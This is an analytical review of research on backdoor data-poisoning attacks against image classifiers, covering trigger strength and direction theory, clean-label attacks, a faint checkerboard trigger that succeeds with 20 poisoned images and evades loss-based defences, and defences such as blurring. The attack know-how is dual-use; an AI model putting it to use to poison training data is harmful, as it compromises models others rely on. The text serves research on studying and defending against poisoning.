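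A trigger of a given size is more distinctive in a direction where clean images vary less. Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A shift of 1 is half a standard deviation in the first direction, and about 62% of clean images lie at least that far from the average. In the second direction, the same shift is two standard deviations, and only about 5% of clean images lie that far out.

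The spread also affects how large the trigger must be. The overlap between clean and triggered Gaussian data shrinks roughly as exp(−s²/2σ²), where s is the trigger's size and σ the spread in its direction. If the error of a clean model falls as n^(−γ) with n training examples, the overlap keeps pace only if

$$s^2 \gtrsim 2\gamma\,\sigma^2 \ln n$$

The calculation above is rough, but Wang and colleagues prove that the threshold for s² grows in proportion to ln n. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 examples would therefore raise the required trigger size by only about 13%. The direction with a spread of 2 would need a trigger four times as large as the direction with a spread of 0.5. If clean data does not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger is enough. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why invisible triggers work, since real images fill only a small part of the space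 of possible pixel values.

The result is consistent with the success of the grid and the ripple, and Yang and colleagues arrive at a checkerboard pattern by a separate argument. But the bound is weak at low poisoning rates. At the 0.2% rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues used, 1/ρ is 500, so the bound is informative only if the model's error on the poisoned mixture is very small. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as the rate approaches zero.

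Their own tests give limited support for the claim about direction. In a simulation, they placed two classes six units apart horizontally, with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and poisoned 20% of 100 training examples. Triggers in the vertical direction, where variance was lower, gave the lowest error on triggered inputs. But that direction is also at right angles to the line between the two classes, so the triggers may have worked because they did not interfere with the natural difference between the classes.

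On CIFAR-10, WaNet and two other attacks changed low-variance directions more than a simple corner patch did. This is only a correlation, and the theorems require a constant shift, which WaNet's warping is not. In the study of attribute triggers, WaNet almost never succeeded when the labels were correct.

### Why a training trigger can be too strong

Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger trigger is always better, but they assume that the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time. In practice, the size of a sticker on a stop sign, for example, may limit the test trigger, while the attacker can choose any strength for the training images. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the test strength fixed and varies only the training strength.

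They assume two equally common classes, +1 and −1, which form Gaussian clouds of the same shape around the averages μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from class −1, adds αv to each example and relabels it +1. The vector v has length 1 and gives the trigger's direction, while α is its strength. The victim fits a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results, by minimising

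$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i\, x_i^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Here θ contains the weights, and the second term penalises large ones. The margin, the quantity inside L, is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. Flynn and colleagues also assume that the trigger is almost at right angles to the natural difference between the classes, and that the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The classifier's learned response to the trigger is v·θ, the amount by which a trigger of strength 1 raises its score.

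The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−t)) for a margin t, shows why this response peaks. Its gradient has size 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A poisoned example with trigger strength α pushes the response upwards by α times this gradient. Suppose the classifier has learned a response of 1 and the natural features contribute nothing, so that the margin equals α. The push is then 0.19 at a strength of 0.5, 0.27 at 1, 0.24 at 2 and 0.03 at 5. A weak trigger has little effect on the weights because α is small, while a strong one soon makes the image so easy to classify that the gradient is close to zero.

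A classifier also needs only a small response to a strong trigger. With a response of 0.5, a trigger of strength 10 raises the score by 5, whereas a trigger of strength 1 would need a response of 5. If the attacker can use only a strength of 1 at test time, the trigger raises the score of the classifier trained at strength 10 by just 0.5.

For the squared loss, ½(1 − t)², Flynn and colleagues obtain a simple formula for the response in the limit of large datasets:

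$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

The constants A, B and C do not depend on α, so the response peaks at α = √(B/C). A finite peak also provably exists for other losses, including the logistic loss, for which the response eventually falls towards zero at least as fast as (ln α)/α.

The formula also resolves the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues. If the test strength rises with the training strength, the trigger changes the score by α·h(α) = Aα²/(B + Cα²), which rises toward A/C. Strengthening the training trigger weakens the attack only when the test trigger is not strengthened too.

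Clean accuracy rises with the trigger's strength during training, because poisoned images that are easy to separate distort the weights on natural features less. The smaller distortion also makes the attack harder, since the natural features of a test image count against the target class.

The direction with the least variance is again the best, although Flynn and colleagues prove this only for the squared loss. In their formulas, the peak response is inversely proportional to the spread in the trigger's direction when the penalty on large weights is negligible. In the earlier example, the direction with a spread of 0.5 would give four times the peak response of the direction with a spread of 2, at a quarter of the training strength.

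### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested the predictions on CIFAR-10's airplane and car classes, with about 9,600 training images and a poisoning rate of 5%. The trigger was a 2×2 patch in one corner. They raised its training strength from 0 to 1.5 and kept the test strength at 0.5. The highest training strength changes a pixel value by about 110 out of 255, and the test strength changes it by about 37.

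The experiment was repeated 25 times with logistic regression, which is a linear method, and with a ResNet-18 network. With both models, the attack's success rate rose, peaked and then fell as the training trigger became stronger, while clean accuracy increased. The logistic regression results closely matched the theory, even though photographs do not follow Gaussian distributions. The ResNet-18 results matter more for attacks on image networks, because the proofs do not cover such models.

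A test of direction compared 20 patterns of equal size, ranging from directions in which the images vary little to those in which they vary a lot. The low-variance patterns worked best against ResNet-18. This is stronger evidence than the two-dimensional simulation because it compares many directions on real images. Strong augmentation could still change the ranking, since a low-variance pattern is useful only if it survives recolouring and distortion. The test also used wrong labels and a poisoning rate 25 times that of the main grid experiments.

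### Training strength against test strength

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks are vulnerable when the trigger at test time does not match the one used in training. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) systematically examined mismatches in trigger intensity. For each of seven attacks, the study varied a single property of the trigger, such as its opacity or size, and tested every trained model at every level of that property.

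The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with a Hello Kitty picture overlaid on 5% of the training images. A failed attack scores about 10%, apparently because the measure includes test images that already belong to the target class.

| Training opacity | Success at test opacity 0.1 | Success at the training opacity | Success at test opacity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.5% | 10.8% | 37.9% |
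| 0.03 | 15.9% | 12.2% | 56.4% |
| 0.05 | 82.2% | 46.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.07 | 94.1% | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 89.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.15 | 55.5% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.2 | 21.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.25 | 11.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.3 | 10.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

When the trigger's test opacity is fixed at 0.1, attack success rises and then falls as training opacity increases, as Flynn and colleagues predict. When the test opacity matches the training opacity, success keeps rising, as Wang and colleagues predict. A model trained with the strongest trigger has an almost perfect backdoor when tested at the matching opacity, but none when tested at 0.1.

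Lin and colleagues conclude that the best training strength roughly matches the test strength. In the linear theory, the training strength that maximizes the response does not depend on the test strength. The Hello Kitty results are closer to the linear theory than Lin and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The best training opacity was 0.07 for test opacities from 0.05 to 0.1, and 0.1 for test opacities from 0.15 to 0.25. It therefore changed little over a fivefold increase in test opacity, although several success rates at the higher test opacities are too close to 100% to rank reliably.

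Lin and colleagues describe the failure on faint triggers as overfitting to the strong trigger used in training. They identified the neurons involved in the backdoor and compared their activity on clean and triggered images. Clean and triggered activity were easier to tell apart when the test trigger was stronger, but harder to tell apart when the training trigger was stronger. This fits the linear explanation, in which a model trained on a strong trigger learns a smaller response per unit of trigger strength. Clean accuracy also tended to be slightly higher with stronger training triggers, as Flynn and colleagues predict.

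Mixing strengths gives further support. With a square patch and a poisoning rate of 10%, no single training opacity kept the success rate above 10.61% at every test opacity. Replacing half of the poisoned images with much fainter versions raised this minimum to between 67% and 93%. In the linear model, the faint examples still push the response upwards after the strong ones have stopped doing so. (The paper's abstract gives 92.77% for opacities of 1.0 and 0.1, but its results table gives that figure for 0.7 and 0.1.)

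A stronger test trigger does not always help. On photographs of faces, a model trained with a patch 8 pixels wide responded to the same patch 99.8% of the time, but to a version 24 pixels wide only 34.1% of the time, close to the level of a failed attack. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between the patches. In the theory, raising the opacity changes only a trigger's strength, while enlarging a patch also changes its direction. According to *Lilith* (2026), researchers still do not understand well when a backdoor carries over to a wider range of unseen triggers.

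The declines seen with very strong triggers in contrastive training and with strongly perturbed carriers in FixMatch have other causes.

### What changes when the labels are correct

Wang and colleagues' proofs cover a broad range of classifiers, but they assume the attacker gives every poisoned example the target label, whatever its original class. Flynn and colleagues' proofs cover only linear models and examples from the wrong class. Neither set of proofs includes pseudo-labels.

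The logistic loss gives a rough estimate of how much a correct label weakens learning of the trigger. Suppose natural features contribute 2 to the size of the margin. The margin then starts at −2 with a wrong label, where the gradient has magnitude 0.88, and at +2 with a correct label, where it has magnitude 0.12. At the start of training, a correctly labelled image therefore contributes about a seventh as much to learning the trigger as a wrongly labelled one.

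Flynn and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their squared-loss calculation extends to it. If the carriers come from the target class and keep their labels, B and C stay the same, and A becomes smaller by a factor of

$$1 + 2\tau(1-\phi)\,g, \qquad g = \mu^{\top}(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}\mu$$

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how clean data varies within each class, I is the identity matrix, and τ is a constant that depends on Σ, λ and the ratio of dimensions to examples. The number g measures how well natural features separate the classes. The response therefore peaks at the same training strength as before, and the low-variance direction is still best, but the response is weaker, and it weakens further as the natural features become more useful. This result, which applies only to a linear classifier, agrees with Turner and colleagues' explanation of why their baseline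 failed.

Turner and colleagues trained a model on correctly labelled images with a faint patch, and a full-strength patch then activated the backdoor almost perfectly, so the response to stronger test triggers does not require wrong labels. There is less evidence that an overly strong training trigger can make clean-label poisoning less effective. SIG, one of the seven attacks that Lin and colleagues tested, adds wave-like stripes and was originally a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, with the test strength fixed at 8, its success rate rose from 12% to 45% and then fell to 13% as the training strength increased from 4 to 20. But Lin and colleagues do not analyse clean-label poisoning separately.

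In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove results for correctly labelled data that hold for any training algorithm. They bound the model's errors on new clean images and on new triggered images in terms of its error on the poisoned training set. These bounds concern whether a backdoor carries over to new images, not which trigger strength or direction is best. The researchers use this theory to derive a trigger that combines adversarial noise with "indiscriminate poison", a change to training data that normally aims to reduce a model's overall accuracy.

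### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. On their account, a defender therefore cannot in general find triggers by looking for unusual images, even if the best triggers lie where clean data is rare.

In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so each poisoned image was a plausible, correctly labeled picture of a cat in a hat. The trained model then tended to classify other images containing hats as cats. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and earlier work found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to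 classify an image as a deer.

Every defence must therefore make some assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate group in the model's internal features, and others assume that the trigger is small. Another assumes that poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean ones, which may be false when the poisoned images are correctly labelled.

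Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define g(k) as the model's average performance on images with a certain feature when exactly k training images contain it. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A successful backdoor must be strong in this sense for some k, because the model responds well to the trigger only when trained on poisoned images. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's trigger first.

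For each attack, they estimated these strengths by training 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They then removed the images that appeared to share the strongest feature, usually 10% of the training set, and trained a new model. The table shows the results for clean-label attacks, with and without the adversarial perturbations of Turner and colleagues.

| Carriers | Share of the training set | Accuracy on triggered images, before | Accuracy on triggered images, after |
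|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 1.5% | 75.6% | 83.7% |
| Perturbed | 5% | 41.9% | 84.8% |
| Unaltered | 5% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| Unaltered | 10% | 52.1% | 84.7% |

The defence restored almost all of the lost accuracy on triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by two to three points. It also worked against four dirty-label attacks. The defence that assumes poisoned images do not improve performance on clean ones did equally well against perturbed carriers, but reached only 71.3% in the last case in the table. That lower figure would be expected if unaltered, correctly labelled images help the model recognise their class.

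Khaddaj and colleagues' assumption can also fail. In one dirty-label test at a 5% poisoning rate, each subset contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. They had to train on smaller subsets to detect the trigger. Training 100,000 models is also far too expensive for most defenders.

The hat example proves that some triggers look like natural features, but not that all do. A regular grid is easy to distinguish from natural features if one assumes that photographs rarely contain grids. Blurring the training images similarly assumes that a model can do without the finest detail. The low-variance result helps explain why that detail is a good place to look for triggers. Blurring would not remove a hat, which is a large, ordinary object.

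## The checkerboard trigger and a comparison of eight patterns

An ordinary object such as a hat can work as a trigger, but Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern that photographs almost never contain. They derived a faint checkerboard from a general assumption about photographs, without training a model or using the victim's data. They then compared it with seven other patterns in clean-label attacks. All eight patterns had the same strength and appeared on the same number of images, so the comparison isolates the effect of the trigger's shape better than the earlier tests of grids, patches and computed patterns.

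### A shift that stands out from natural variation

A fixed trigger shifts every image by the same amount in the same direction. Yang and colleagues wanted this shift to be large relative to the natural differences between clean images. They considered a linear classifier that tries to tell triggered images from clean ones by giving each image x a score w·x, where w contains one weight for each colour value. The Fisher ratio measures how well the scores separate the two groups:

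$$J(w) = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[w^{\top}p] - \mathbb{E}[w^{\top}x]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[w^{\top}p] + \mathrm{Var}[w^{\top}x]}$$

The triggered image is p = x + αδ, where δ is the pattern, with values between −1 and 1, and α is its strength. Suppose the trigger moves the average score by 10. The ratio is 0.02 if the scores of clean images have a standard deviation of 50, and 12.5 if their standard deviation is 2.

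The trigger changes the average score but not the variance, because it adds the same amount to every image. With the best possible weights, the ratio becomes

$$J_{\max} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of clean images. Its inverse gives the most weight to directions in which clean images vary least, in line with the low-variance result of Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues.

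This formula has two drawbacks for an attacker. It favours colour patterns, because colour varies less than brightness in photographs, but the filters in a network's first layer mostly detect edges in brightness. Yang and colleagues therefore used the same pattern in the red, green and blue channels. The other drawback is that estimating Σ requires the training data. They replaced the estimate with the assumption that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. A pattern then stands out more the more its neighbouring pixels differ, and the task is to maximise

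$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} (g_i - g_j)^2$$

Here g is the brightness pattern, with values between −1 and 1, and ℰ is the set of pixel pairs that touch horizontally or vertically. Each pair contributes at most 4, and only when one pixel is +1 and the other is −1. In a checkerboard of +1s and −1s, every pair in ℰ has opposite values, so every pair reaches this maximum. The only other solution is the same checkerboard with the signs swapped.

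At a strength of 10, the trigger raises half of the pixel values by 10 and lowers the other half by 10, so average brightness stays the same. The grid used by Shejwalkar and colleagues, in contrast, only brightens pixels.

### The sum on a small grid

A 4×4 grid is small enough to check by hand. These are a checkerboard, horizontal stripes and a checkerboard of two-pixel blocks:

$$\begin{matrix}+&-&+&-\\-&+&-&+\\+&-&+&-\\-&+&-&+\end{matrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{matrix}+&+&+&+\\-&-&-&-\\+&+&+&+\\-&-&-&-\end{matrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{matrix}+&+&-&-\\+&+&-&-\\-&-&+&+\\-&-&+&+\end{matrix}$$

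The grid has 12 horizontal and 12 vertical pairs of neighbours, and each pair that differs adds 4 to the sum. In the checkerboard all 24 pairs differ, so the sum is 96. In the stripes only the 12 vertical pairs differ, which gives 48. In the block pattern only the four horizontal and four vertical pairs that cross a block's edge differ, which gives 32. A uniform grid has a sum of 0.

The best pattern depends on which pixels count as neighbours. Diagonal neighbours in a checkerboard are always equal, while in the stripes all 18 diagonal pairs differ. If a diagonal pair counts η times as much as a horizontal or vertical pair, the stripes score 48 + 72η and beat the checkerboard when η exceeds 2/3. On large images the threshold is close to 1/2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave diagonals out, so they don't have to choose a value for η. The checkerboard is therefore the best pattern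 under one simple description of photographs, but other reasonable descriptions can favour a different pattern.

### Eight patterns on CIFAR-10

To test the patterns, Yang and colleagues added each one to 20 randomly chosen target-class images, 0.4% of the class, and trained a ResNet-18. They used a pattern strength of 10 in both training and testing.

Two of the patterns came from data instead of the assumption about neighbours. The researchers estimated Σ from all 50,000 clean training images and searched for the arrangement of plus and minus ones that maximised the original formula. One search allowed each colour channel to have its own pattern, and the other required all three to share one. Each search stopped when no single sign change improved the result, so a better pattern may exist.

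The table also gives the sum of squared differences for each fixed or random pattern, on the small grid and on a full CIFAR-10 image. The sums for the two kinds of noise are averages.

| Pattern | Sum, 4×4 grid | Sum, 32×32 image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 96 | 7,936 | 95.72% |
| Estimated from data, brightness only | – | – | 93.48% |
| Vertical stripes | 48 | 3,968 | 84.01% |
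| Horizontal stripes | 48 | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Two-pixel blocks | 32 | 3,840 | 33.9% |
| Estimated from data, with colour | – | – | 10.23% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 48 | 3,968 | 4.15% |
| Uniform noise | 16 | 1,323 | 0.64% |

The checkerboard did slightly better than the brightness pattern estimated from real images, so the simple assumption about neighbours did not weaken the attack here. The colour pattern is a more serious problem for the theory. The search that produced it had the most freedom to find a pattern that a linear classifier could separate from clean images, yet the attack mostly failed. A trigger can be statistically very unusual and still be hard for a network to learn, as Yang and colleagues expected when they ruled out colour.

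The checkerboard has both the highest sum of squared differences and the highest success rate, but the sum is a poor guide to how well the other patterns work. On the small grid, blocks have a much lower sum than stripes because few block edges fit into it. On a full image, stripes, blocks and salt-and-pepper noise all have about half the checkerboard's sum, yet their success rates range from 4% to 84%.

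### Contrast or regularity

Salt-and-pepper noise makes each pixel +1 or −1 at random, so half of all neighbouring pairs differ on average, as in stripes. Its failure means that contrast between neighbours is not enough. (Uniform noise is a less fair comparison, because most of its values lie well below the maximum strength.)

Regularity is a plausible explanation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. A filter that detects alternating columns responds strongly all across a vertically striped image, and these responses add up. Random noise varies across the image, so a filter that matches one part is unlikely to match the next. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that a structured pattern fits the network's built-in tendencies better than arbitrary fine detail does.

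Augmentation adds to this advantage. A random crop that shifts a checkerboard by one pixel only swaps its signs. Noise shifted by one pixel no longer lines up with the original, so the network has to learn many versions of it from only 20 images.

A checkerboard and its one-pixel shift cancel when averaged, so a linear classifier trained on randomly shifted images would learn almost nothing from the trigger. A convolutional network can detect both versions, so the trigger's success depends on properties of the network that the derivation's linear model leaves out.

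The theory of Yu and colleagues does not explain why noise fails either. Their bound on the attack's error is tightest when the trigger is similar on every image and acts as a shortcut, meaning it makes two groups of examples linearly separable when they were not before. A noise pattern that the attacker draws once and reuses is identical on every image, and judging by the sum of squared differences, it should be as separable as stripes.

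Regularity alone cannot account for the whole ranking, because the two sets of stripes are equally regular but differ by 26 points. Left-right flips do not explain this difference, since they swap the signs of vertical stripes and leave horizontal ones unchanged, which should favour the horizontal ones. Perhaps the photographs contain more fine horizontal lines than vertical ones, which would make horizontal stripes stand out less, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

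Regularity is also not strictly necessary. Luo and colleagues had some success with random noise when they poisoned about half of the target class. Regularity may mainly reduce the number of images an attack needs. This somewhat supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that a trigger should repeat, though only for supervised training. A more direct test would fill a small square with random plus and minus signs and repeat it across the image, giving a regular pattern with about the same contrast as salt-and-pepper noise. If this pattern worked much better than ordinary noise, regularity would be the reason.

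### Other datasets and networks

Yang and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and CelebA, a collection of portraits that they sorted into eight classes by whether the person wore make-up, smiled and had an open mouth. Two versions of the paper give different settings for ImageNet-100, and the table includes both. The trigger has the same strength in testing as in training throughout.

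| Dataset | Carriers | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Strength | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 20 | 0.4% | 10 | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 50 | 10% | 10 | 96.39% |
| CelebA | Random | 20 | under 1% | 10 | 100% |
| ImageNet-100 | Random | 600 | about 46% | 10 | 0.08% |
| ImageNet-100 | Smoothest | 600 | about 46% | 10 | 57.33% |
| ImageNet-100 | Random | 520 | about 40% | 16 | 83.76% |

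The 600 poisoned ImageNet-100 images are 0.46% of the training set, which the paper describes as a low poisoning rate, but they make up almost half of the target class. The attack is therefore far less efficient on large photographs than on small ones.

The choice of which images to poison mattered only on ImageNet-100. Yang and colleagues explain that fur, leaves and other fine textures hide the checkerboard, so they ranked the images by average edge strength and poisoned the smoothest. On CIFAR-10 the same selection made no real difference (95.27% against 95.72%). Their explanation fits the idea that a trigger works by causing a shift that is large relative to natural variation. But smooth images may also have fewer natural features for the network to use, which would make them hard to classify, like the images Turner and colleagues recommend poisoning. Measuring how well a clean model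 classifies the smoothest images would help to separate the two explanations.

The attack's success rate depended little on the target class. It ranged from 90.35% to 96.78% across the ten CIFAR-10 classes and from 79.25% to 87.63% across ten ImageNet-100 classes at the higher strength. Narcissus's success rate varied widely between classes. The checkerboard's consistency also rules out that it simply fools any model, poisoned or not, because an unpoisoned model could not assign the same triggered images to ten different classes.

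The attack succeeded less often against two transformers trained on CIFAR-10 than against any of the four convolutional networks, even though the researchers used 100 poisoned images for the transformers instead of 20.

| Network | Type | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 20 | 95.53% | 98.83% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 20 | 94.55% | 95.72% |
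| VGG16 | Convolutional | 20 | 93.06% | 92.13% |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | 20 | 92.67% | 89.09% |
| CCT | Transformer with convolutional layers | 100 | 88.38% | 76.06% |
| ViT-Small | Transformer | 100 | 83.72% | 53.58% |

Yang and colleagues point out that more accurate networks learned the backdoor more readily, and the two columns do give the same ranking. The table fits equally well with the explanation that repeated patterns suit convolutional filters, since the purely convolutional networks come first, the mixed design next and the pure transformer last. Testing transformers with higher clean accuracy, trained on the same poisoned images, would show which explanation is better. When the trigger strength was doubled at test time, the two transformers reached 99.89% and 94.58%, so even ViT-Small had learned a substantial response to the trigger.

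### Fewer images and fainter triggers

With only one poisoned image, the attack succeeded 99.15% of the time when the attacker raised the trigger strength from 10 in training to 20 at test time.

Earlier theory makes this less surprising but does not explain it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) constructs an attack that needs only one poisoned example for both types of model. That example is just the trigger's direction multiplied by a strength r, with a label the attacker chooses. A large enough r lets the attacker steer the gradient during training. The single image in the CIFAR-10 experiment lacked these advantages because it was an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph with a faint pattern.

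The training trigger could also be much fainter. With 20 images, a training strength of 4 and a test strength of 10, success was 95.92%, practically the same as when both strengths were 10. Flynn and colleagues predict that, for wrongly labelled data, success peaks at a particular training strength. An attacker would see similar success rates near such a peak, but two points cannot establish that it exists.

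### Earlier attacks with 20 images

Yang and colleagues tested nine earlier clean-label attacks with the same 20 images and, where the method allowed it, the same strength of 10. Most almost never worked. The table compares these results with two tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Yu and colleagues, who ran each attack at its own preferred strength.

| Attack | 20 images | 500 images, Yang and colleagues | 500 images, Yu and colleagues |
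|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (wave-like stripes) | 0.36% | 92.5% | – |
| Narcissus | 0.53% | 50.1% | 92% |
| Label-consistent | 0.57% | 23.12% | 96% |
| Invisible Poison | 0.60% | 73.1% | 98% |
| Sleeper Agent | 0.70% | 61.3% | 71% |
| COMBAT | 6.08% | 92.18% | – |
| Hybrid | 7.04% | 90.53% | – |
| Yu and colleagues' attack | 10.18% | 93.1% | 93% |
| Attribute trigger | 34.99% | 95.12% | – |
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 100% | – |

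Sleeper Agent tries to make images from only one other class look like the target, so its figures cover only that class. The attribute trigger visibly changes the picture and has no comparable limit on strength. It did better than the checkerboard on ImageNet-100, with a success rate of 93.4% against 57.33% for the smoothest carriers.

The first column shows how these attacks perform under conditions that most of them were not designed for. Turner and colleagues relied mainly on a fully visible patch, and Yu and colleagues tested their attack with 300 to 1,000 images. The number of images also matters by itself. When Zeng and colleagues earlier tested label-consistent poisoning with 25 images, it succeeded only 3.21% of the time, even with a full-strength patch at test time.

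The Narcissus result is harder to reconcile with the original one, a success rate above 97% with five more images. The later comparison used a lower strength and targeted airplanes instead of birds. Doubling the test strength to 20, still less than half the original 48, raised the success rate only to 2.14%. The lower training strength probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since the original attack still had some effect at far lower strengths. The target class, the test strength and details of the reimplementation may all have contributed.

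Other attacks gained more from a stronger test trigger. At double strength, COMBAT's rate rose from 6.08% to 48.73% on CIFAR-10, and both COMBAT and Hybrid exceeded 87% on CelebA. The checkerboard still had the highest rate on all four datasets among attacks with limited strength, but not all of the others were close to zero.

The middle column seems to understate what several attacks can do with 500 images. Yang and colleagues say they ran each earlier attack in its published setting, but five of the column's figures match, after rounding, those that Yu and colleagues obtained by capping the strength at 16 in both training and testing. Without the cap, label-consistent poisoning rose from 23% to 96% and Narcissus from 50% to 92%.

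Results for the older attacks also vary between studies. With a tenth of the target class poisoned, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports success rates of 48.18% for SIG and 1.78% for label-consistent poisoning, while Yang and colleagues report 92.5% and 23.12%. Because its rates were so low, the 2026 paper poisons half of the class in its main tests. These differences are too small to explain the checkerboard's advantage at 20 images, but the exact size of that advantage depends on how well each attack was reproduced.

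### Loss during training

Anti-backdoor learning and similar defences rely on poisoned images having an unusually low loss early in training. This assumption goes back to *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), which tracked the loss for nine attacks on CIFAR-10. The loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for every attack, and it generally fell faster for stronger attacks. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

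However, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, that would be the entire target class. They also found that the loss fell faster at higher poisoning rates, so their results are weak evidence about an attack with 20 images.

Contrary to the expected pattern, Yang and colleagues found that the checkerboard images had a loss similar to that of clean images, or even higher. Anti-backdoor learning therefore singled out clean images instead of poisoned ones. The attack still had a success rate of 97.63%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.24% to 91.37%. ESTI, another defence that separates images by their loss, left the success rate at 97.23%. A third defence, ASSET, is designed to push poisoned images towards a high loss. It detected a quarter of them but also flagged 38.53% of the clean images.

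The small number of poisoned images probably explains much of this. With 256 images in each training step, only about one step in ten includes a poisoned image. *BackdoorBench* (2024) similarly found that at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, individual poisoned examples have large gradients but are too few to dominate the updates. It also found that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, especially with more poison or a stronger trigger. The corner patch of Gu and colleagues was an exception in some tests. The loss on examples with this patch fell more slowly than on clean ones, although the model eventually learned the backdoor well.

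*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) also reports that models learn some backdoors faster than clean data and others more slowly. Its defence therefore compares how an example's loss changes throughout training with how the loss changes for examples known to be clean. Some newer defences still rely on low loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) repeatedly selects low-loss examples to obtain a subset with a high share of poison, and uses a subset of 10,000 as an illustration. If the data contained only 20 poisoned images, at most 0.2% of that subset could be poisoned.

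The model could have learned the checkerboard early and still shown an ordinary loss, because the loss on a correctly labelled image depends on its natural features as well as on the trigger. The checkerboard might at first make an image harder to recognise, as the perturbations of Turner and colleagues do, which would hide the trigger's benefit in the average loss. Tracking the attack success rate during training would be a more direct test. Yu and colleagues did this for their own attack with 500 images and found a fairly high success rate from the start. Yang and colleagues do not report the success rate during training for 20 images.

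### Blur and coarser patterns

Like the grid, the checkerboard is vulnerable to blurring. A Gaussian blur with a width of 1 pixel reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 95.72% to 0.67%, while clean accuracy was 93.08%. A milder blur that left about a third of the contrast had no effect on the attack. Strong JPEG compression also defeated the default pattern, as did removing enough of the finest waves.

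Checkerboards with larger squares keep more of their contrast when blurred, but they are harder to learn (33.9% for two-pixel blocks). Yang and colleagues found that a coarser pattern could withstand much of this filtering when they poisoned more images. Blur therefore works against the finest checkerboard but not against every regular pattern. Heavier filtering to remove coarser patterns also removes more of the detail that the model needs.

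The researchers tested one defence that uses the exact pattern to measure how much of the checkerboard an image contains, then subtracts that amount. The attack still succeeded 50.04% of the time, and 99.78% when they tripled the trigger's strength at test time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model continues to rely on the trigger, but this doesn't explain what it responds to. The defence should produce the same image whether or not the trigger was added. The only differences should come from pixels close to black or white, where the trigger would push values beyond the permitted range and the attacker has to cut them off. Either the model reacts to these small differences, or the defence did not work exactly as its formula describes.

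### Whether it would work on unlabelled images

Yang and colleagues tested only supervised training, in which the 20 poisoned images keep their correct labels. The checkerboard covers the whole image and repeats, as Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for triggers in semi-supervised learning, and it resembles their grid. But the grid was weaker with fewer than 100 poisoned images, and the checkerboard would face the same obstacles in FixMatch. Strong augmentation rotates and distorts images, which can smear a pattern only one pixel wide. If the checkerboard also makes the poisoned images harder to recognise, as their relatively high loss might indicate, some of them might not get the right pseudo-label, and losing even a few of the 20 could weaken the attack.
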